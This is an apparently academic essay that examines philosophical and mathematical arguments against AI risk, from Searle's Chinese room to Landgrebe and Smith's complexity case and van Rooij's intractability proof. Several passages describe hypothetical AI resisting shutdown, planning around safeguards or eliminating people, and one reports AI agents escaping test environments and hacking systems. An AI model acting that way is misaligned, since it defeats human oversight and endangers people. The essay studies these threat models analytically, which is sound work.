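The room is meant to establish the third line. The usual objection, the "systems reply", is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. After Searle used the Chinese room in 1999 against the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Moravec (1999) made a version of this objection in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*. He estimated that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols in those notes, and that Searle was wrong to look for it in the person's head. Searle's standard answer to the systems reply was that he could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese.

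Philosophers still disagree about who is right. But the argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it can't show that a computer will perform worse than a person at anything.

### Searle's review of Bostrom

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be disastrous without hating anyone. If its only goal were to calculate as many digits of π as possible, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources, since more computers would help, and to eliminate people, since they might switch it off. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons.

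Searle reviewed the book in *The New York Review of Books* that October. He added a claim about computation to the Chinese room, which the blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes at length. When a person adds 2 and 2, the person really is adding, whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical changes, which count as addition because conscious people interpret them that way. Searle thought that for similar reasons Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess. He then argued:

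1. A computer has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own, only electrical states that people describe in those terms.
2. If we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, the malice has to be real.
3. Without consciousness, there can be no real malice.
4. So superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger.

Searle granted that someone could easily program robots to kill every human they recognised. So he accepted that a machine without motives can kill people, but denied that it could set out to do so on its own.

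The second step is mistaken because Bostrom was not worried about malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, points out that Bostrom had anticipated the objection. His definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious, and in a footnote that names Searle, he wrote that the question of "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to the book. Searle discusses neither passage in his review.

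MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Russell argues that if a program controls *n* variables, but the goal people have given it depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and is scored only on output and cost, not on how much waste goes into the river. If releasing more waste saves a little money, the program will release as much as it can, without any intent to cause harm.

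Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, reversed Searle's claim that a machine's behaviour is irrelevant if its inner processes are wrong. He argued that the danger lies in the behaviour and that the inner processes are irrelevant. Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, and nobody thought their safety depended on whether they were conscious.

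The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave the most careful reply in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* He accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and shows that Searle's conclusion still doesn't follow. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate everything a human brain does outwardly. Such a computer would contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, even if they involve no experience. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, where "z" stands for "zombie". Because a person can form a new desire, such as the desire to wipe out humanity, the duplicate must be able to form the corresponding z-desire, or it wouldn't duplicate the person's behaviour.

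Häggström gives an everyday example from chess. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores each resulting position. The scoring formula has many adjustable values, which the program tunes by playing a huge number of fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that win. It may end up giving high scores to positions that combine certain pawn arrangements with two rooks on the c-file, one of the columns of the board. It will then tend to move both rooks there whenever it can, though no programmer told it to. The program has formed a z-desire, and it plays just as well whether or not that counts as a real desire.

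In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips realises that people will try to stop it, and so forms a z-desire to get rid of them. Häggström asks why a superintelligent program couldn't form this z-desire if existing programs can form z-desires about rooks without supervision. Samuel would have rightly called both z-desires subsidiary intentions, since they derive from a purpose that people supplied. But Bostrom's argument only requires a machine to derive such intentions and act on them.

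Searle also argued by analogy with artificial hearts. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, so an artificial heart has to duplicate what a real heart does. He thought an artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the brain's power to produce consciousness. This may be right about consciousness, but some processes produce the same result when a computer simulates them. A simulated calculation gives the right sum, and a simulated chess player gives moves that win real games. Planning seems to be like this, because its product is a plan, and a plan works equally well whoever or whatever made it.

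### Bishop's humanity gap

In a television interview in December 2014, Hawking predicted that AI "would take off on its own" and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, thought that Hawking was right to see a threat to human existence but wrong about its source. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, gives three reasons why computers will never match the whole of the human mind. One is the Chinese room and another is Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem. The third is Bishop's own argument against conscious computers, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies":

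1. When a robot's program runs on a particular input, it goes through a definite series of states.
2. Over the same period, any ordinary object, such as a rock or a cup of tea, also goes through a series of physical states.
3. We can pair the two series off, so that each state of the rock stands for one state of the program. In that sense the rock has run the program too.
4. If running the program were enough to make the robot conscious, the rock would be conscious as well. By choosing other pairings, we could find countless other conscious minds in it.
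5. This is absurd, so running a program does not produce consciousness.

Chalmers objects that a computer running a program would also have responded correctly to other inputs, and a rock wouldn't. In his 1999 letter, Moravec accepted that rocks might contain minds but argued that those minds could not affect us, because the pairings needed to find them are too complicated for anyone to work out.

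Even if Bishop is right, we can't infer from his argument what robots can do, because it is only about experience. The rock and the robot have the same series of states, but only the robot can open a door. The argument sets such differences aside, but how dangerous a robot is depends on them.

Bishop concludes that there will always be a "humanity gap" between minds and computers. He predicts that, however good AI becomes, a human mind working with an AI will be more powerful than the same AI on its own. He also doubts that a computer without understanding could form its own goals, so he sees no reason a robot would try to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to.

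Chess players tested this kind of partnership early. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in Spain against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. At that stage, people who knew when to trust their programs could still contribute a good deal.

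The advantage didn't last, because chess programs kept improving. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled one of the best programs was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, top players now draw nearly all their games. This counts against the prediction that the human-computer partnership will always be stronger, at least in chess. Bishop could reply that he expected computers to keep improving at particular tasks like chess, and that the gap concerns broader abilities. But then he would need to name a task where the human partner will keep making a difference.

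A person who always accepts the AI's advice does as well as the AI alone. To do better, the person has to overrule it sometimes and be right more often than wrong when they do. This gets harder as the AI improves. If events move quickly, checking the AI's decisions can also be a disadvantage, as Wiener warned in 1960.

Bishop's prediction would offer limited comfort even if it were true, because it compares an AI that has human help with one that doesn't. People trying to stop a dangerous AI might not have an equally capable AI they could trust, and the dangerous AI might have human helpers too.

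Bishop was much more worried about autonomous weapons. He advised a campaign group for robot arms control, and he doubted that machines could obey the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, keep their response proportionate and judge whether force is necessary. He quotes an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could see what was happening, but an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

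He also feared that automated systems would escalate a conflict faster than people could react. His light-hearted example is a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, which two sellers' programs priced at more than $23 million on Amazon in April 2011. One program set its price just below its competitor's and the other about 27 per cent above, so each round of adjustments raised both prices by roughly a quarter. Bishop imagined armed robots on the border between North and South Korea escalating in a similar way, ending in nuclear war.

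So Bishop rejects the inference that a machine without a mind can't be dangerous. In his view, some machines are dangerous *because* they don't understand what they are doing. In 2021 he repeated his case against machine understanding, citing a toy turtle that researchers had altered so that an image-recognition network classified it as a rifle from every angle they tested. Mistakes like this are evidence against human-like understanding, but they could also cause a weapon using the network to fire at someone standing near the turtle.

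### Nicolelis: the brain is not computable

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, became known for experiments in which monkeys moved robotic arms with brain signals. At a scientific meeting in Boston in 2013, he attacked Kurzweil's forecasts of superintelligence and of people copying their minds into computers. He argued that the brain is not computable because its most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. He compared it to the stock market, whose movements nobody can calculate in advance.

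Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel developed the argument in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). They proposed that neurons send separate pulses, which a digital computer can represent, and together also produce continuous electromagnetic fields, which in turn influence the neurons. They held that no Turing machine could reproduce this interaction, and they cited Gödel's theorem in support.

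But a process can be nonlinear and unpredictable and still be computable. Weather is one example, and meteorologists simulate it every day. A small error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast for next month is wrong, but the simulated weather still behaves like weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the person it was copied from and still think like a human. Continuous fields don't change this by themselves, since a computer can approximate most continuous processes as closely as we like. The brain is also noisy, so it is hard to see how its intelligence could depend on differences much smaller than the noise.

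If Nicolelis were right, Kurzweil's forecast that people would copy their minds into computers would be wrong. Kurzweil's other forecast doesn't depend on copying a brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without imitating his neurons, and a machine that could plan better than people wouldn't have to imitate theirs either. Nicolelis was more worried about what computers do to people. In *The True Creator of Everything* (2020), he warned that constant use of digital systems could make people think more like computers, much as Dreyfus had feared.

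### Marks: nothing to worry about

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, used more of these arguments against AI risk than anyone else. His *Not to Worry–AI Isn't Going to Take Over* (2017) responds to Musk, who had called AI probably our biggest existential threat. Marks begins with the halting problem, which no computer can solve, and then states that our brains go beyond Turing machines "in many ways". He adds the Chinese room and the Penrose-Hameroff theory and concludes that computers will never take over.

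The halting problem doesn't support the claim about brains, because nobody has shown that people can solve it either. Marks takes from Searle the conclusion that computers have no minds, and from Penrose the conclusion that they will always fall short, without mentioning that Searle would deny the second. Searle thought a computer could behave exactly like a person, so his argument doesn't limit what computers can achieve. Penrose thought computers couldn't do this, but his case depends on the Gödelian argument, which most logicians reject.

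Marks did recognize that the reassurance applies only to computers. If engineers ever turn the Penrose-Hameroff theory into a working device, he wrote, "be afraid. Be very afraid." He made the same remark in Mind Matters' *Human Consciousness May Not Be Computable*, naming Skynet, the military computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The warning follows from his premises, since an artificial mind would be something to fear if having a mind is what would make a machine dangerous.

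But his discussion of another film shows that a machine doesn't need a mind to be dangerous. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL tries to kill the astronauts because they are interfering with the mission's main goal. Marks blames careless programming, saying HAL's programmer failed to specify that human beings were more important than the mission. He agrees with Musk that people might produce "something evil by accident", since computers do what we tell them.

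This is very close to what Wiener, Russell and Bostrom were worried about. Marks presents it as a reason not to fear computers that go rogue, but the astronauts are in the same danger whether or not HAL has gone rogue. He also shows that the error is hard to correct. He suggests that HAL would have been harmless if it had followed Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. He then points out that a robot following this rule would disarm a police officer who was about to stun a fleeing murderer. He says the rule needs amending, but he doesn't explain how a programmer could know that the amended rule was good enough.

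In 2021 Marks criticised the futurist George Dvorsky, who had written about how a superintelligence might destroy humanity. Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians* compares such warnings to arguing for a flat earth. Marks cites Penrose, Searle and the Lovelace test, devised by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, which a program passes by producing something its designers cannot explain. He claims that no program will ever pass. He compares AI to electricity, which is still dangerous but has been made acceptably safe by devices such as circuit breakers.

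Safeguards will probably reduce many of the risks of AI but, unlike electricity with a circuit breaker, an AI system might plan around them. Russell had argued that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation, even if nobody gave it that aim, because it can't complete its task once it is switched off. Marks ignores this possibility because he thinks computers have no intentions, but Häggström's chess program shows why that reason is not enough to rule it out.

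### Does danger require a mind?

The dismissal depends on the premise that a machine would need whatever computers lack to be dangerous. Large-scale harm seems to require less. A system has to be able to affect things that matter, such as computer networks, money or weapons, and to choose actions that work even when people try to stop it. Its goal also has to conflict with what people need. A machine could meet these conditions without having any inner experience or recognising any Gödel sentence.

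Uncomputable insight is the least plausible requirement for a machine to be dangerous. Nobody has explained why a machine would need it to break into a bank or design a weapon. People might always keep some advantage over machines, but it might not help them in a conflict, just as the side with better mathematicians doesn't necessarily win a war.

Consciousness is harder to rule out as a requirement for dangerous AI, because nobody knows what it does for us. MIRI concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do, or to understand other minds. Searle can't appeal to this possibility, since he allowed that an unconscious computer could duplicate a person's outward behaviour. It would also be reassuring only if computers could never become conscious and never became good at planning. If a computer did plan as well as a person, either it would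 be conscious or consciousness would not have been necessary, and it could be dangerous in both cases.

Whether a machine needs understanding to be dangerous depends on what "understanding" means. A machine that couldn't predict how people and objects would respond to its actions would plan poorly, and so be less able to carry out a complicated plan against human opposition. In this practical sense, the kind of danger Bostrom describes does require understanding. But Searle's argument is about understanding as something a person experiences. The Chinese room has full practical understanding, and its answers would be as useful to someone planning a crime as those of a person who understood Chinese in Searle's sense.

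In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported that December. The agents were ordinary computer programs, so this is some evidence that such programs can do these things even if Searle is right that they have no motives and Penrose is right that they have no insight.

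These incidents are far from a machine takeover, and they don't show that an AI could defeat a determined attempt to stop it. A defender of Searle could also say that the agents did not act "all by themselves", because people built them and set them to work. That human role matters for deciding who is responsible, but it didn't stop the agents from breaking into the systems.

To show that computers will never be dangerous in the way Bostrom feared, someone therefore has to identify a practical ability that a dangerous computer would need and prove that no computer can have it. In 2022 the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith tried to do this with an argument about the mathematics of complex systems.

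## Do newer proofs from complexity show that general AI is impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and a second edition in 2025. They argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, so superintelligence is impossible too and nobody needs to worry about it. In 2024 Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues published a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

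Landgrebe and Smith argue from the complexity of physical systems such as brains, while van Rooij and colleagues argue from computational complexity, meaning the time and memory that a computation takes. Neither argument relies on Gödel's theorem or requires the mind to do anything uncomputable.

### Systems without an adequate model

A colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out the book's argument in steps, which come down to this:

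1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour we can capture in explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system in normal operation, but it becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. Complex systems take in energy from outside and never settle into equilibrium. They evolve, they behave differently in different contexts, and their range of possible states can change. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that explicit rules can't determine what matters in a situation, and Landgrebe and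 Smith extend this kind of doubt to mathematical models in general.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the case and answer its critics. They count all organisms and all inanimate nature as complex. This makes the fourth step hard to interpret, because scientists model nature all the time. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial and approximate models exist, so they must mean that no model of a brain could be good enough for AGI. The main question is then how good such a model would have to be.

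### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

The most mathematical part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly speaking, if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible examples at once. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, a single molecule eventually spends equal time in every equal part of the bottle, so its history matches a snapshot of all the molecules together. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is:

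lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over time in a single run, and the right side is the average over all possible runs. If the two differ, or if the time average never converges, the process is non-ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

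Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents, but the average is about $13,000 because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it is also very easy to model. We have just calculated both averages, and a few lines of code could simulate the game for any number of players. Anyone who understands the calculation knows not to stake everything on it round after round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such a simple example "does not generalise to real complex systems". But it shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model mathematically, so they also need to show that real complex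 systems lack the regularities that make the gamble easy to model.

### From changing data to the limits of machine learning

They connect non-ergodicity to AI through the theory of machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to make as few errors as possible on its training examples. Its average error on n examples is:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Developers hope that a low average error in training means a low error in use. Statistical theory supports this hope if the training examples and later cases come from the same fixed distribution, meaning that the probability of each kind of case doesn't change.

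Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always differ from the training examples. Low error in training therefore doesn't guarantee low error on later cases. They conclude that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces.

The loss of a guarantee is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a learning system, but it doesn't show that the system will fail. Non-ergodic processes can also be easy to learn. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time, and somebody draws one at random and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because every run averages either 90 or 10 per cent heads, while the average over all runs is 50 per cent. A program that had learned only the overall average would do no better than guessing,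 but one that had learned to identify the coin from the first few tosses would soon be predicting correctly 90 per cent of the time.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that life keeps producing new coins. It does, but how well a learner copes with them depends on how much they have in common with the old ones. We have to find that out by observation, and it may vary between tasks.

Landgrebe and Smith made a forecast of this kind about conversation in their book. Rapaport quotes them as saying that it is "impossible to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. They reasoned that every remark changes the context for the next, so after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. When Rapaport reviewed the book, he thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately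 to whole conversations, although he agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that it did not understand them. The number of possible conversations turned out not to matter much, because a learner doesn't have to see each one in advance if they share enough patterns.

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case against a common argument that general AI is possible. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. Some people infer from this that a network could reproduce human behaviour. But the theorem shows only that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them, and it assumes that the function is fixed.

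### Computable once known

A more ambitious objection to their thesis starts from Deutsch's claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, which many people now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The objection then runs as follows:

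1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its state changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the change over a time t is U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and the forces within it.
3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as accurately as we like.
4. So nothing rules out simulating a brain in principle.

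Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the principle is a conjecture. They also point out that a simulation needs the Hamiltonian and the starting state. For a brain, this would mean describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody can measure all that. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the many paths the brain might take, and so would not predict an open environment. This last point does little to support their case, because a living person also follows only one path and can't predict an open environment, but is still intelligent.

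In the course of this reply they make an important concession. They do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". They claim that the equations, measurements and starting conditions "cannot be obtained". They call themselves strict materialists and deny that intelligence involves anything non-physical. Penrose holds that no program can match the mind. Landgrebe and Smith allow that the right calculation might be one a computer could carry out, but hold that people will never find out what it is. (Elsewhere in the same paper they call processes that nobody can model "not computable", which blurs this difference.)

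A claim about what people will never find out is hard to prove. Rapaport points out that "cannot" might mean here either that no mathematical method *known today* can model complex systems or that there *could not be* such a method. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second. They compare their result to the unsolvability of the halting problem, but Turing's successors proved that by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, and the book offers no such derivation. It surveys existing methods and their failures, and cites the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required, which may be a reasonable opinion but doesn't show that such mathematics is impossible.

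### Whether engineers have to model a brain

Even if nobody ever produces an adequate model of the brain, AGI is still possible if engineers can reach the same abilities some other way. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith describe AI as applying mathematics to model, primarily, the functions of the human brain. Rapaport notes that this definition mentions the brain's *functions*, which something other than a brain might also perform. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying how it works inside, from simulating it, which requires only the same results. He thinks most AI researchers want the results.

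They don't need the results of any particular brain either. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within it, a point Rapaport credits to his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro. Rapaport compares the book's argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though people got there by rocket.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that Rapaport had misread them. He had used some form of the word "perfect" 33 times, they wrote, but they had never demanded a perfect emulation. They argued that people can't model any complex system well enough, including a parrot that finds food in a situation it has never met. Because we don't understand how the parrot does this, they said, we have no idea how to build a machine that does the same, at any level of accuracy.

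This answers the charge of perfectionism but keeps the assumption that builders must first understand what they are copying. Evolution produced parrots without understanding anything. Landgrebe and Smith insist that engineering is different, because engineers can meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts what their product will do. But engineers have often built things without a model that complete. Rapaport points out that the book's examples of systems that resist full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, and people built both. The developers of large language models know how the training procedure works, but they can't predict from theory what a new model will be able to do, so they train it and then test it.

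Landgrebe and Smith also set a very high standard for some purposes. They wrote that self-driving cars need the reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, so a car that fell short of this standard could still be as safe as a person. An unreliable machine is a poor product, but it might still be intelligent or dangerous. Rapaport remarks that an AGI could miss a pun or respond badly in an emergency and still "rule the world".

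### How brains cope with what they have not seen

Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They take the idea from the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal behaves intelligently when it suddenly responds appropriately to a new kind of situation, without trial and error. But this is a problem for their argument, because a brain is itself a finite physical object that has learned from a limited number of experiences. If no finite learner can cope with changing conditions, brains should not be able to either.

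One way out would be to say that brains aren't computers. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, finds an argument for this in their work, which he calls the Coping Argument:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems in our surroundings.
2. We cope with those systems.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by adequately modelling some of them.
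4. So our brains are not computers.

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, people don't cope, since they are often surprised by the weather, the stock market and each other. If it means getting by, it doesn't require an adequate model, and a computer might get by too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon criticizes fails, but denied having made it.

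Landgrebe and Smith still need to explain how people handle new situations. The obvious explanation is that no situation is entirely new. Someone who visits a foreign city for the first time already knows how streets and shops work and how hungry people behave. Rapaport adds that every thinker has to ignore most of what is going on, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be unable to act. On this view, people get by with rough, partial models that carry over from one situation to the next, and how far machines can do the same is an open question. Landgrebe and Smith have not said what other method the brain might use, and as materialists they can't appeal to anything beyond physics.

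They do point to practical skills that people use without being aware of them, and claim that no suitable training data for these skills could ever exist. This may be a real obstacle for programs that learn only from text, but it is less clear why it would stop a robot that learned from its own attempts.

Simon also argued that even if there are limits on how well any computer can cope, some computers might still be dangerous because they are better than people at gaining power. Landgrebe and Smith answered that only something with a will can seek power, and that computers can never have a will. This answer is close to Searle's argument that computers have no desires, and is no longer about complex systems. Häggström's reply to that argument applies here too: a chess program can pursue a goal effectively whether or not it really wants anything.

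### Contaminated tests and new problems

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI systems' high scores on many tests are untrustworthy. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from open-source projects. The best systems scored near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of these problems that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this selection. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the solutions had been in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

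Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder. Some of the flaws that OpenAI found would also have made models look worse than they were, because the tests rejected correct solutions.

The paper gives similar evidence about other tests. In some multiple-choice tests, commercial models could guess a *wrong* option that researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith summarize the problem by citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

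This is a fair criticism of many benchmarks. As Landgrebe and Smith say themselves, it weakens the evidence for general intelligence in machines but is not evidence that it is impossible. They go further and predict that machines will fail if evaluators keep replacing the test material with material that was not available during training, because the machines will meet sequences of words and symbols they have never seen.

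SWE-bench Pro already gives some evidence about this forecast. It reports that its problems come from commercial code that was not publicly available, so the models are unlikely to have trained on the solutions. A program that failed on everything new would have solved almost none of them, but the leading models solved nearly a quarter.

A defender of Landgrebe and Smith could say that the models had seen similar code, and that well-defined programming problems are nothing like the open-ended situations of ordinary life. Both points have some merit. But human programmers also rely on having seen similar code, and if recombining familiar methods to solve a new problem doesn't count as coping with novelty, people rarely cope with it either. The new theorems that AI systems have proved pose the same problem for this defense.

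Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the weakness shows up in practice, because code written by language models contains many errors and often doesn't account for how the rest of a system works. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example. Yet in the same footnote they call language models very effective for software engineering if people carefully review the output. A system that failed at anything new would be little help to a programmer, since almost every project needs some code that nobody has written before.

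None of this demonstrates AGI, and no amount of progress short of AGI could refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will ever achieve it. But their argument was supposed to explain why machines do badly outside familiar tests, and they acknowledge that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests that resist contamination. This partial success is hard to reconcile with a fixed mathematical barrier, unless the barrier lies well beyond the problems in those tests.

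### A theorem about learning to act like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant mechanism for the sake of argument, accepting that some program behaves as people do. They ask whether anyone could find such a program by machine learning. They argue against the forecast that AGI is inevitable and the habit of treating AI systems as models of the human mind.

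They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a source of perfect data. Each item consists of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random guess is acceptable. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do better than that by a margin ε(n), which can be very small. The margin may shrink as n, the length of the description of a situation, increases, but not faster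 than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same lenient standard.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable by linking it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem we get a supply of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. We know in advance that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems that most experts believe have none. The proof then goes like this:

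1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to her method.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on new strings, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
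5. This procedure is fast and almost always right, so it solves Perfect-vs-Chance. But that problem has no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

They argue that since the problem is intractable even under these ideal conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data. They conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They think the same applies to systems meant to copy only a major part of human thought, such as language or reasoning.

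### What the proof leaves out about people

The University of Toronto computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in step 2 in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any strings and labels that a computer can generate quickly. A method could learn well from human behaviour and fail completely on such data, just as someone can learn French without being able to break codes.

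Human behaviour has a lot of structure that the proof doesn't use. For example, people who play chess follow its rules, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences. If the data can be anything, the theorem shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Secret codes are the standard example, because people design them to make the pattern hard to find.

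Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that programs have already learned. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and conclude that no program can feasibly learn to label them. Neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

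The low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set for success makes the problem worse. If their theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible method could produce human-like responses even slightly more often than random guessing does. A random string of letters is almost never something a person would write, whereas the output of a language model usually is. They attribute AI's apparent success to undemanding tests, and they are right that stricter tests often reveal differences from people. But a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance. They could also reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more and more complicated, but they would then need a further argument to show that the difficulty begins at the level of complexity people deal with.

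The paper's claim about real engineers has the same gap. Perfect data would make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the engineers', but the need to handle every possible kind of data makes it much harder. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for learning from people.

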